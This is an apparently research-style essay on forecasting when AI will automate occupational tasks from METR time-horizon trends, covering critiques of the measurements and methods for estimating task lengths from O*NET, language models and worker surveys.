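So task length still matters on a flat curve. A task ten times longer reaches any given success rate nine months later, a delay not much shorter than on METR's trend at its recent pace. But that delay is small compared with the almost 11 years AI takes to go from usually failing at a task to usually succeeding. A forecaster using a flat curve therefore gains more from finding out how reliable the AI must be than from measuring the task's length precisely. On a steep curve, a tenfold error in length matters more than whether the required success rate is 80% or 90%.

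The last row of the table also shows that even a crashing wave takes two to four years. Similarly, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), a press release for the April version, describes METR's evidence as showing AI models going from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding in just a few years. This is much faster than a rising tide, but a worker who followed AI's results on a particular kind of task would still see the change coming.

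### Whether the flat curve is real

The survey tested only single short answers to scenarios that supplied all the facts. The models didn't have to open files, use software, find missing information or go back and forth with other people. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that raters had confirmed the scenarios were realistic and representative of the task.

These limits could also make the curve look flatter than it is for whole jobs, because they probably remove more from long tasks than from short ones. The restaurant task is nearly complete as written. A specialist who spends a week designing a leadership program would presumably spend much of it learning what the company's managers want, what its union will accept and which employees could take part. The scenario already includes the budget, the staff turnover, the limits on time away from work and the goals of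 the program.

The length of the answers raises a similar problem. The researchers told GPT-5 to write scenarios that someone could answer well in three pages or less, so even the longest tasks end in a short document. They argue that the 700-word limit would, if anything, hurt AI most on long tasks and so make the curve steeper. Also, 84% of answers were under 600 words, which suggests that the limit seldom constrained them. This is a good reply to the worry that the limit held the models back, but it remains unclear whether a 600-word plan can stand in for a week's work.

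Raters may also have been more lenient with long tasks. *Rising Tides*, a blog post drafted with the help of AI, raises this possibility and questions some of the time estimates, including the full week for the leadership program. It gives no data, but the concern is reasonable. A rater can find a mistake in a restaurant check by adding it up, whereas it takes months to learn whether a leadership program produces good supervisors. The rater therefore has to judge whether the plan sounds competent, and language models are good at writing text that does. The researchers concede that rating the final answer may measure performance imperfectly, though they expect this to add noise without biasing the results much.

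*Rising Tides* also says that many raters probably guessed they were grading AI, because AI developers use Prolific to collect data. That could have made them stricter or more generous, but it would change the slope only if it affected short and long tasks differently.

The researchers' checks can't rule out these problems, because they all used the same kind of scenario and the same grading method. Within those limits, the curve stayed fairly flat across different models, occupations and standards of quality. In a stronger test, AI and people would complete week-long tasks, and experts would compare the finished work without knowing who did it. Until then, the evidence for a flat curve is good for short written answers but much weaker for the long projects that many forecasts are about.

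The choice of tasks probably also raises the success rates. GPT-4 had removed the tasks where it predicted that a language model would save little time, and GPT-5 had rewritten the rest so that a language model could answer them. The April version adds that the survey probably overrepresents occupations whose workers are easy to recruit, and that other occupations may be harder to automate. But current models would probably score higher on the same scenarios, because the newest models in the survey date from August 2025 and the 60% average includes some that were already weak by then.

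### How others read the result

METR doesn't seem to have replied publicly. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) presented the April version as evidence against fears that AI will replace workers en masse. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He warned readers not to be fooled by gradual change, since success rates of 80–95% by 2029 could still transform the economy. The projections fit Clark's reading better, because they concern the speed of change, and Mertens and colleagues themselves think substantial disruption is possible. A rising tide also leaves workers fewer alternatives, because AI also improves at the other written tasks they might move to.

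Clark also took the study as support for METR's broad trend. Both studies find that AI can handle longer and longer tasks at a given success rate. But they differ on how much a task's length affects AI's chance of success, which forecasters need to know to estimate from a task's length when AI will be able to do it.

The success rates don't measure the share of jobs, or even of tasks, that companies could hand over to AI. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, notes that the most capable models in the survey produced usable work about two-thirds of the time, which could mean either that AI does some tasks well every time and others badly, or that it does each task well only some of the time. The survey doesn't show which is true, because each model answered each instance only once. Either way, a company has to pay people to find out where it can trust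 the AI, check its work and do the rest.

Those costs can rule out automation even where AI is capable. In earlier research on computer vision, Thompson's group studied about 1,000 visual tasks, such as checking a bakery's ingredients for spoilage. Only 23% of the wages paid for those tasks went to work that was worth automating at the prices of the time, because a system costs about the same to build for a corner bakery as for a bread factory. Language models are much cheaper to start using, so Thompson expects this barrier to be lower for written work.

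## The case that horizons measured on software say little about jobs

Skeptics of task-length forecasting mostly accept that AI agents are completing increasingly long software tasks. They doubt that we can predict from this when AI will take over other occupations, or even most of a software engineer's job. Some think METR measured its tasks badly, while others find the measurements reasonable but think a job has little in common with a series of self-contained tasks that a program can grade.

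### The ten-minute puzzle

In *Where's my ten-minute AGI?*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked why AI had automated so little short work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) In spring 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. If those horizons applied to work in general, AI should have managed most ten-minute tasks at least four times in five. Office work includes many such tasks, so AI should have been doing much of it without people, but people were still doing tasks such as answering their own emails.

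Perhaps workers hadn't tried the tools. Ho cites a 2025 survey in which 27% of respondents never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their work, 14% said they didn't understand the tools, and 12% said they didn't trust them. The most common answer could describe either a workplace where AI didn't help or one that had never tried it.

Ho thought the choice of tasks was probably the most important explanation. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks that took people a median of under two minutes, the best systems completed a little over 40% of tasks and people completed about 73%. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original horizon paper, wrote for METR in January 2026 that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. One recent Claude model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee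 in the real world. These gaps help explain why people still did work that involved clicking through programs or handling objects, but not why they still handled email, since language models did well on most short written tasks in the survey by Mertens and colleagues.

Reliability is another possible explanation, because many tasks need a success rate of 95% or more. Ho estimated that requiring 99% success would cut a one-hour horizon to less than a minute. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by four, and it had shortened the horizon by the same factor. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, so by the same rule the horizon would be about 100 times shorter than at 50%.

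Applying that rule to the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 gives a 99% horizon of about 16 minutes, though this is only a rough extrapolation. If other work resembled METR's tasks, AI's unreliability would no longer be a good reason for people to do ten-minute tasks themselves. It was never a very good reason for people to write their own email, because they can read a draft before sending it.

Ho's remaining explanation is that jobs bundle tasks together. To answer one of Ho's emails about a possible job, an AI would need to know whether Ho was interested and when Ho was free. To follow up on a project, it would need to know what people had said in an earlier conversation. A reply takes ten minutes only because the writer already knows these things. Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but recording everyone's conversations would raise privacy and security problems.

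Mertens and colleagues' scenarios supplied this kind of context, which may be why the models did so well on them. Missing context therefore seems to explain more of the email puzzle than an inability to write does.

By the end of 2026, AI can do much more, but the puzzle remains for longer work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. The two best averaged 65% on the graders' checklists. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the newest, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

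The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. An agent succeeds if human reviewers think a reasonable client would accept its work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. By March 2026 METR had estimated a software horizon of about 12 hours, so a forecaster who applied it here would have expected agents to succeed on roughly half the projects. In July the best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. These projects come with a client's brief and files, so missing context probably explains fewer of the failures than it does for email. Many require visual work, where AI has been weaker.

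### Doubts about the measurements

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's horizons are unreliable even for software. Of the 35 groups of tasks Witkin checked from METR's HCAST collection, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks without solutions. Models may have seen this material in training, so some of their successes could come from memory.

Witkin is more worried about how METR timed the humans. METR recruited its HCAST baseliners mostly through its employees' professional contacts and used about three successful attempts per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed, so Witkin thinks most had a financial reason to work slowly. The baseliners were also new to the projects. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the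 instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On real problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than baseliners. A model with a five-hour horizon might therefore be doing tasks that take an experienced employee one hour.

Some of the errors make AI look worse than it is. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

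The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise METR's programming problems in *The latest AI scaling graph* but call its time scale arbitrary. The time needed to answer a question depends on the question, and they think one reasonable set of tasks could give GPT-4 a 30-second horizon and another a 20-minute horizon. They also ask where songwriting would go on the scale, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years.

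The two horizons they imagined for GPT-4 differ by a factor of 40. The choice of tasks within software seems to matter much less, judging by how METR's estimates changed when it revised its task set. But the horizons for software and visual computer use differ by at least a factor of 40.

In May 2026, when METR's graph had reached 16 hours, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. Marcus also mocked the "trillion pound baby" fallacy of seeing a baby double its weight in four months and expecting it to keep doubling until college. Marcus argued that much of the recent progress probably came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic verification. Employers may not care whether a neural network or a tool did the work, but the difference matters for forecasting because progress that depends on automatic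 checking may be slower in work that is hard to check.

Marcus predicted that Anthropic's Mythos would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps under 10%. Fable 5's record of 16.1% two months later is consistent with the 20% figure, though Fable 5 is a different model from Mythos.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, questions the more basic assumption that a task is harder because it takes longer. The freelance projects give her doubt some support. 新智元 reports that in programming, tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, but that this relationship broke down on the index.

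### Why people keep doing tasks that AI can do

METR warns that an 8-hour horizon on its tasks doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, and gives three reasons. First, eight hours is how long the work would take someone new to it, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, and an experienced employee could do more in that time. Second, the tasks are mostly software work, and horizons vary greatly between fields. Third, most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score, and AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

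Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Suppose an engineer has to help an agent ten times a day, for six minutes each time. A better agent needs help only five times a day, but its mistakes occur in longer and more complicated work, so each takes 12 minutes to fix. The engineer still spends an hour a day helping. Kwa says that to find out how much time AI saves, researchers would have to measure how long people spend prompting it, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the rest of the work themselves.

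AI research is a good occupation to check for this remaining work, because AI companies have the best agents and badly want to automate the job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes the success rates that OpenAI published in November for tasks its researchers had delegated to agents. The last row of the table is our rough estimate, from a logistic curve through each month's two success rates.

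| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |

The October horizon is about a twelfth of the 27 hours METR reported in November. The comparison is approximate because the two figures cover different models and tasks, and because the researchers changed which tasks they delegated during the year.

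The averages also don't show large differences within the job. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on models in training but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a model after training. A company could give the checks to agents and still need the same person for the coding.

Someone also has to decide what the agents should do and whether the results are good. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and choose which ideas to pursue, and those interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop." In October the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent eight hours only assigning and checking this work would have about 84 minutes for each agent workday. OpenAI expects overall research progress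 to be slower than its measures of agent use suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

Before a company can use an agent, it has to connect the agent to its systems and decide who approves the agent's changes. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Claude did nearly all the technical work, but the company still needed an engineer who understood enough to answer.

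People may also keep doing a task because AI costs too much. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and Udinmwen reports that the figure reached $23,000 a day. That may be worth it for an AI company, but few employers would spend that much to help an office worker.

Laws can do the same when they require a licensed person to approve the work, as with many engineering plans. They can also restrict the AI itself, as when US export controls interrupted the Remote Labor Index's test of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects.

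### How far the replies go

Forecasters who use time horizons can accept many of these criticisms and still defend the method. If AI's horizon on real work is always the same fraction of its horizon on METR's tasks, the forecast date moves by a fixed amount, only two to four years even if the real-work horizon is 100 times shorter. This is a good answer to complaints that METR's baseliners were slow, as long as they were about equally slow on short and long tasks.

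Witkin doubts that they were. Experts have little room to be faster on very short tasks, but they might finish long ones in a fraction of the baseliners' time. Suppose the baseliners' times are right for one-minute tasks but ten times too long for ten-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. Progress from one minute to ten hours, which looks like 9.2 doublings, would really be 5.9. A measured doubling time of seven months would then be about 11 months, and one of 3.6 months would be 5.6. The error would be serious, but growth would still be exponential. ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times barely change doesn't rule this out, because METR's public data didn't allow a test of whether stronger baseliners had done the harder tasks.

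The discount for real work may not be constant either. OpenAI's figures imply that the 50% horizon on delegated research tasks doubled about every five months between March and October, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. Naam compares horizons at 80% success, using scores on a broader capability index to estimate METR's horizon for the same models. These estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the discount stayed at 33-fold and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon on real work would reach a given length about 18 months after METR's. But Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, and the delay would keep growing if the gap kept widening.

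Proponents also point out that skeptical readings of particular models have quickly become outdated. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when it came out in October 2025, and Fable 5 scored more than six times as high eight months later. Some of that gain came from a better agent program, in which one agent criticized another's work and sent it back for changes. When Ho first tried to automate parts of the job at Epoch AI, AI failed every task, and Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. AI's average checklist score of 65% on Epoch AI's later, larger set of tasks suggests that this is changing faster than Ho expected, though the score doesn't mean that AI completed 65% of the tasks.

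AI is also taking on more of the work inside AI companies. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Such gains are a good reason not to treat today's failures as permanent. But a forecaster can't infer from them how long a company will take to give agents the information they need, reorganize the work around them, or get permission to use them. Those delays may not shrink as the horizon doubles, so anyone forecasting when AI will actually do a job has to estimate them separately.

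## Estimating how long occupational tasks take

Time-use surveys can't supply the task lengths that O*NET leaves out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the American Time Use Survey's categories are too broad to measure individual work tasks. The survey can't show, for example, how much of a lawyer's day went to drafting contracts.

Researchers have tried several ways to fill this gap. Most of them wanted time shares, meaning the part of a worker's time that each task takes up. Time shares and task lengths are closely related:

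daily time on a task = times per day × length of one instance

A barber who gives eight 30-minute haircuts a day spends four hours cutting hair. An economist estimating how much of the barber's work a machine could take over needs the daily total, while someone forecasting from task length needs the time per haircut. Dividing a task's daily time by the number of times it is done each day gives its length, so studies of time shares can also help with forecasting.

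### Assuming that all tasks take equally long

The simplest way to get time shares from O*NET is to assume all tasks in an occupation take equally long. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) converts O*NET's frequency bins into yearly counts, from 1 for "Yearly or less" to 260 for "Daily" and 2,080 for "Hourly or more." It averages each task's counts across workers, counting zero for those who never do the task, then divides that average by the occupation's total to get the task's time share. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a 2016 paper by Brandes and Wattenhofer as an earlier attempt to turn frequencies into time shares without estimating how long each instance takes.

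Bouquet and Sheffi estimated the share of work time taken by each of 11,775 tasks in 661 occupations. On average, the three largest tasks in an occupation together took up about 31% of the time. To test their assumption about task length, they recalculated the shares with non-routine tasks taking longer than routine ones. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new shares when non-routine tasks took twice as long, and 56% when they took five times as long. They argue that frequency matters most because it varies by a factor of up to 2,080, whereas task lengths are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten.

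That limit seems too low for jobs that include both five-minute phone calls and week-long reports. The test also gave all non-routine tasks the same length, so it couldn't show what happens when their lengths differ. In any case, the method is no use for forecasting from task length, because if every task in an occupation takes equally long, the forecast date will be the same for all of them.

### Asking language models

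A language model can estimate the length of any task at almost no cost. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory gave Claude 100,000 of its conversations with users and asked how many hours a competent professional with the necessary background and tools would have needed to do the same work without AI. They then matched the conversations to O*NET tasks and took the median estimate for each task.

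The average estimate was 1.4 hours. Estimates averaged 2.0 hours for management tasks, 1.8 for legal tasks, and between 0.3 and 0.5 for food preparation, repair and transportation tasks. Medians were necessary because Claude sometimes gave extreme answers. For example, Anthropic mentions programming tasks that Claude estimated would take people years.

These figures measure the length of the work people brought to a chatbot. Someone who spends a week on a market study might ask Claude only to summarize three articles. A single conversation can also cover several O*NET tasks. The food preparation figure comes from work such as planning a menu, because a chatbot can't do the cooking.

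Tamkin and McCrory estimated time shares more directly, by giving Claude the full list of tasks in an occupation and asking how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each. Claude estimated, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code.

Claude's estimates of task length were fairly consistent. When the researchers reworded the question, the logarithms of the old and new estimates had a correlation of about 0.9. The researchers tested accuracy on 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects whose developers had estimated the time in advance and then tracked the time they spent. Claude saw only each task's title and description.

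| Estimates compared with tracked time | Rank correlation | Correlation of logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude, after seeing ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The developers' own estimates explained about 45% of the variation in the logarithms of the actual times, compared with 21% for Claude's. This difference matters for forecasting because forecast dates depend on the logarithm of a task's length. Anthropic concludes that Claude's estimates are only slightly worse than the developers', which is true of the rank correlation, a measure of how well the estimates put tasks in order.

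Claude also overestimated how long short tasks take and underestimated long ones. Forecasts based on such estimates would put the automation of short tasks too late and of long tasks too early, so automation would look more sudden than it should. The hackathon team's task lengths may have the same problem, since they also came from a language model.

In a later report, Anthropic (2026) used nearly the same question on a new sample and got an average of 3.1 hours for conversations on its website and app. For requests that other companies' software sent to Claude, the average was 1.7 hours. The increase from 1.4 to 3.1 hours may not mean that people were bringing Claude longer tasks, because the earlier figure averaged the medians for each task, which limits the effect of extreme answers, while the later one seems to average individual conversations. Anthropic warns that none of its new measures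 are exact and claims only that they are directionally accurate. Such measures can show that legal work takes longer than menu planning, but a forecaster also needs to know how much longer.

Other researchers have also used language models to estimate how long tasks take. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compares estimated times with and without AI, as Anthropic did, using records of programmers working with agents. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had a model simulate a worker doing each O*NET task with a chatbot. The simulation lists the steps of the task, the normal time for each step and the time the chatbot would save. Someone who knows the job can see which step looks wrong, but the times still come from a language model.

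*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) infers a task's length from how well AI models do on it. It estimates each task's difficulty from the successes and failures of many models, then uses METR's tasks to convert difficulty into human time. On those tasks, difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. The method needs scored attempts by AI models, which don't exist for most O*NET tasks. It would also make a forecast circular. If a task takes people ten minutes but AI finds it hard, the method will estimate a much longer time, so length will seem to predict AI success even where the time people actually take does not.

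### Asking workers

People's estimates of how long their own work takes are not very accurate either, even though they should know more about their jobs than a language model does. The developers in Anthropic's test knew their projects well, but their estimates explained less than half of the variation in actual times. The raters in the MIT FutureTech survey also reported task lengths, but only for written tasks.

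Surveys also cost more than language models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid $1,290 to 86 workers in five occupations and could use the answers of 52. At that cost per occupation, surveying all 876 occupations in their study would cost about $226,000, while the language model they used for most of the work cost $250. A government statistics agency could afford such a survey, but it would have to ask for more information, because these workers only judged which tasks take longer.

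### Fitting ranked tasks into a working day

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first asked a language model how long each task takes. When they multiplied the answers by O*NET's task frequencies, the total was more hours than people work. They then asked the model which of two tasks takes longer instead, and used the length of the working day to convert the answers into hours.

The first step is to convert O*NET's frequency bins into times per day. "Hourly or more" becomes seven, "Several times daily" two and "Daily" one. For rarer tasks, the conversion uses government survey data on how many hours a week and weeks a year people in the occupation work. Workers who don't do the task count as zero.

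Next, GPT-5.2 compares every pair of tasks in an occupation and judges which takes longer to do once. It can also answer that they take about the same time or that it can't tell. The researchers discard those answers and any others to which the model gave a probability below 70%. They turn the rest into a ranking with the Copeland method, a voting rule that ranks each option by its wins and losses against all the others. This gives a complete order even if the model's answers are inconsistent, such as A longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A.

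The last step is a linear program, a standard way of finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints. For one occupation it is:

maximize w(top) − w(bottom)

subject to

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ = 7

wᵢ ≥ wⱼ + ε, for each task i ranked directly above a task j

wᵢ ≥ 0, for every task

Here w is the length of one instance in hours, f is the number of times per day, and ε is a minimum difference between neighboring tasks in the ranking. The first constraint makes the tasks fill a seven-hour day, which leaves an hour of the usual eight for lunch and for work that isn't on O*NET's list. Many solutions may satisfy the constraints, so the program maximizes the gap between the longest and shortest tasks. The researchers chose this goal because they expect the gap to be large in most occupations.

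Suppose an office job has three tasks. The worker writes a report once a week (0.2 times a day), reviews a file once a day and answers an inquiry seven times a day. The report takes the most time and the inquiry the least. Let ε be 15 minutes.

The report is so rare that adding an hour to its length uses only 12 minutes of the day, while adding an hour to the inquiry's length uses seven hours. The program therefore maximizes the gap by making the two frequent tasks as short as it can. It gives the inquiry zero minutes and the file review 15, which leaves 6.75 hours a day for the report. At 0.2 reports a day, each report takes 33.75 hours.

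The researchers also tried spreading time as evenly as possible across tasks, which gives each task in the example a third of the day. The table compares both solutions with the assumption that all tasks take equally long.

| Task | Times per day | Length, largest gap | Length, most even time | Length, all equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a report | 0.2 | 33 h 45 min | 11 h 40 min | 51 min |
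| Review a file | 1 | 15 min | 2 h 20 min | 51 min |
| Answer an inquiry | 7 | 0 min | 20 min | 51 min |

Even a correct ranking doesn't determine how long the tasks take. The first two solutions have the same frequencies, ranking and seven-hour day, but the report takes almost three times as long in one as in the other, and the time for the file review differs by a factor of nine.

### How well the lengths hold up

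A real occupation has more than three tasks, which leaves less room for different solutions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues searched for the solutions that differed most from their own in daily time spent on each task. Averaged across the 876 occupations, the largest difference they found was 1.5 hours, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences across an occupation's tasks. They consider this small compared with a seven-hour day, and the result is reasonable for time shares.

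When a task is rare, a small error in its estimated daily time becomes a large error in its estimated length. For a task done once a year, overestimating the time by three minutes per working day adds about 12 hours to the estimated length. Rare tasks are also often the long ones that AI can't yet do.

The minimum difference ε is another reason why few solutions remain. If an occupation has 20 tasks, each done once a day, and each must be at least 15 minutes longer than the next one down, the tasks would take at least 47.5 hours a day. To fit them into seven hours, ε can be no more than about 2.2 minutes. At that limit the only solution is a set of evenly spaced lengths from zero to 42 minutes, and the spacing comes from ε and the length of the day rather than from evidence about how much longer one task takes than another.

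This problem was common in practice. In 64% of occupations, the researchers had to drop the ranking constraint for at least one task, starting with the shortest, before the program had a solution. They note that few solutions remain by this stage, so the choice of goal makes little difference to their results. The lengths therefore depend less on that choice than those in the three-task example, but they could still be inaccurate.

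The researchers checked the rankings by asking workers in five occupations to compare the same kinds of task pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree on half of them.

| Occupation | Workers | Method and workers' combined ranking | Average worker and combined ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human resources managers | 10 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
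| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 10 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Lawyers | 10 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Software developers | 11 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Customer service representatives | 11 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A tau between 0.50 and 0.66 means that the two rankings order 75% to 83% of pairs the same way. The result for customer service narrowly missed statistical significance. Overall, the method agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker did, which is good evidence for the rankings in these five jobs. All five are mostly office jobs, so the results don't show how well the model ranks the tasks of a roofer or a nurse.

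The lengths also had a rank correlation of 0.54 with those from Anthropic's conversations. This is weaker support than it seems, because both sets of estimates rely on language models, which could make the same mistakes. The comparison also isn't fully independent, because the researchers chose the 70% cutoff from four options partly for how well it matched Anthropic's time estimates. Choosing from so few options probably didn't raise the correlation much. Like the workers' answers, a rank correlation also can't be used to detect whether every task really takes three times as long as estimated.

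Nobody has compared these lengths with measured times, which would be the most useful test for forecasting. The instructions to the model would complicate that test. For a task that takes many sessions, such as writing a book, they define one instance as a day's meaningful progress. That is sensible for estimating how a day divides up, but it means the comparisons can't distinguish a three-day project from a three-year one. A separate problem is that a task statement may not have a single length.

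### What changes when time counts

Time shares matter because studies of AI exposure often treat an occupation's tasks as equal or nearly equal in size. A widely cited method by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counts a task as exposed if a language model could greatly reduce the time it takes, and gives supplemental tasks half the weight of core tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the distinction between core and supplemental tasks explained only 1.3% of the variation in their estimates of task time. They recalculated exposure by weighting tasks by time share instead.

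| Occupation | Exposed share of tasks | Exposed share of working time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 80% | 68% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |

A language model could help a massage therapist write treatment plans and keep records, but these tasks take up little of the therapist's day. Forest workers spend most of their time on tasks such as cutting trees and operating machinery. Actuaries spend most of their time analyzing statistics and calculating premiums, which are exposed to language models, and much less on the unexposed tasks of negotiating terms and testifying before public agencies.

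Exposure fell for most occupations but rose for those that were already the most exposed. Of the 25 most exposed occupations, 11 dropped off the list, and nine of those were clerical or customer service jobs. Economists, statisticians, actuaries and credit analysts were among the occupations that replaced them. Some of the jobs that dropped off are still highly exposed. Exposure for bookkeeping clerks rose from 76% to 80%, but it rose more for other occupations.

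Results for single occupations depend on task lengths that nobody has measured. In the three-task example, the report takes up 96% of the day under one goal and 33% under the other. If AI could help only with the report, the job would be almost fully exposed under the first goal and one-third exposed under the second. Across all occupations, however, the researchers found that changing the goal did not substantially change the distribution of exposure. The overall distribution is therefore more reliable than the figure for a single occupation, such as the 89% for actuaries.

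The two ways of estimating time shares also disagree. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked tasks by O*NET frequency alone, the ranking was significantly correlated with their estimated time shares in only 131 of 876 occupations. In those 131, the correlation was negative on average, so more frequent tasks tended to take up less time. Bouquet and Sheffi's method assumes that more frequent tasks take up more time. They estimate that tasks exposed to software built on language models make up 42% of work but 52% of wages. That result probably depends partly on assuming that a phone call takes as long as a financial analysis.

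Anthropic combined task time, task frequency and Claude's success rate to estimate how much of a worker's day Claude could handle. Data entry workers rank near the top, although people use Claude for only two of their nine tasks. One of those two, entering data from documents, takes up most of their time. Microbiologists rank lower than the number of their tasks people use Claude for would suggest, because they spend much of their day on hands-on laboratory research. If the hours in this calculation are weekly totals, as in Anthropic's earlier work, adjusting them for frequency would count frequency twice.

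Weighting tasks by their share of working time could also change the hackathon team's forecast. Even if about 80% of remote work tasks take eight hours or less, those tasks may not take up 80% of working time. If the longest tasks take up much of the working time in analytical jobs, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' results suggest, AI will be able to do less of the work in those jobs than the number of tasks implies.

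### How many months the errors are worth

Nobody has measured how accurate these methods are across occupations, but we can make a rough estimate. In the MIT FutureTech survey, the median task took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and the longest tenth took at least 25 hours. If the logarithms of task lengths follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of tasks are within a factor of 5.6 of the median. A forecaster who knew nothing about a task and always guessed the median would typically be wrong by roughly that factor.

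Estimates with a correlation of r reduce this spread, measured in logarithms, to √(1 − r²) of its original size. On software tasks, 89% of the spread remains with Claude's correlation of 0.46, and 74% with the developers' correlation of 0.67. The table gives these errors in months.

| Source of the length | Typical error | Shift if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Shift if it doubles every 7 months |
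| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The middle length for every task | 5.6 times | 9 months | 17 months |
| As accurate as Claude on software tasks | 4.6 times | 8 months | 15 months |
| As accurate as the developers | 3.6 times | 7 months | 13 months |

These errors can go in either direction and remain after correcting for any consistent bias. About a third of tasks would have larger errors. Estimates could be more or less accurate outside software. The table suggests that current estimates of task length improve a forecast surprisingly little. Using Claude's estimate for each task, instead of the same middle length for every task, makes the typical forecast date only one or two months more accurate.

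In a forecast for the whole economy, many of these errors cancel out because some tasks are longer than estimated and others shorter, but errors shared by all the estimates don't. The most worrying shared error is the tendency to underestimate long tasks. The best models' horizon of 27 hours is already longer than about nine-tenths of the tasks in the MIT survey, so the forecast is now mostly about when AI will reach the longest tenth. If those tasks take five times as long as estimated, AI will reach them eight months later than forecast on the faster trend and 16 months later on the slower one.

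## What counts as one task

Estimating how long a task takes requires first deciding where it starts and ends. METR does this for its benchmark tasks, but an O\*NET statement only names an activity. "Train people in computer system use" could mean showing a colleague how to reset a password or teaching a whole department to use a new system.

The table shows how this affects a forecast. The working times are illustrative, and the dates again start from the 27-hour horizon of November 2026.

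| O\*NET statement | Instance | Working time | Date if D = 3.6 months | Date if D = 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train people in computer system use | Show a colleague how to reset a password | 15 minutes | Already reached | Already reached |
| | Prepare and teach a 90-minute class | 8 hours | Already reached | Already reached |
| | Train a department throughout a change of system | 160 hours | August 2027 | May 2028 |
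| Write fiction or nonfiction prose | An afternoon's article | 4 hours | Already reached | Already reached |
| | A long magazine feature | 40 hours | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| | A novel that takes four years | 8,000 hours | May 2029 | September 2031 |

The longest training instance takes 640 times as long as the shortest, and the novel takes 2,000 times as long as the article. Even at the faster doubling time, choosing the longer instance instead of the shorter one delays the forecast date by nearly three years for training and more than three for writing. A time estimate as inaccurate as Claude's on software tasks would typically move the date by only eight months.

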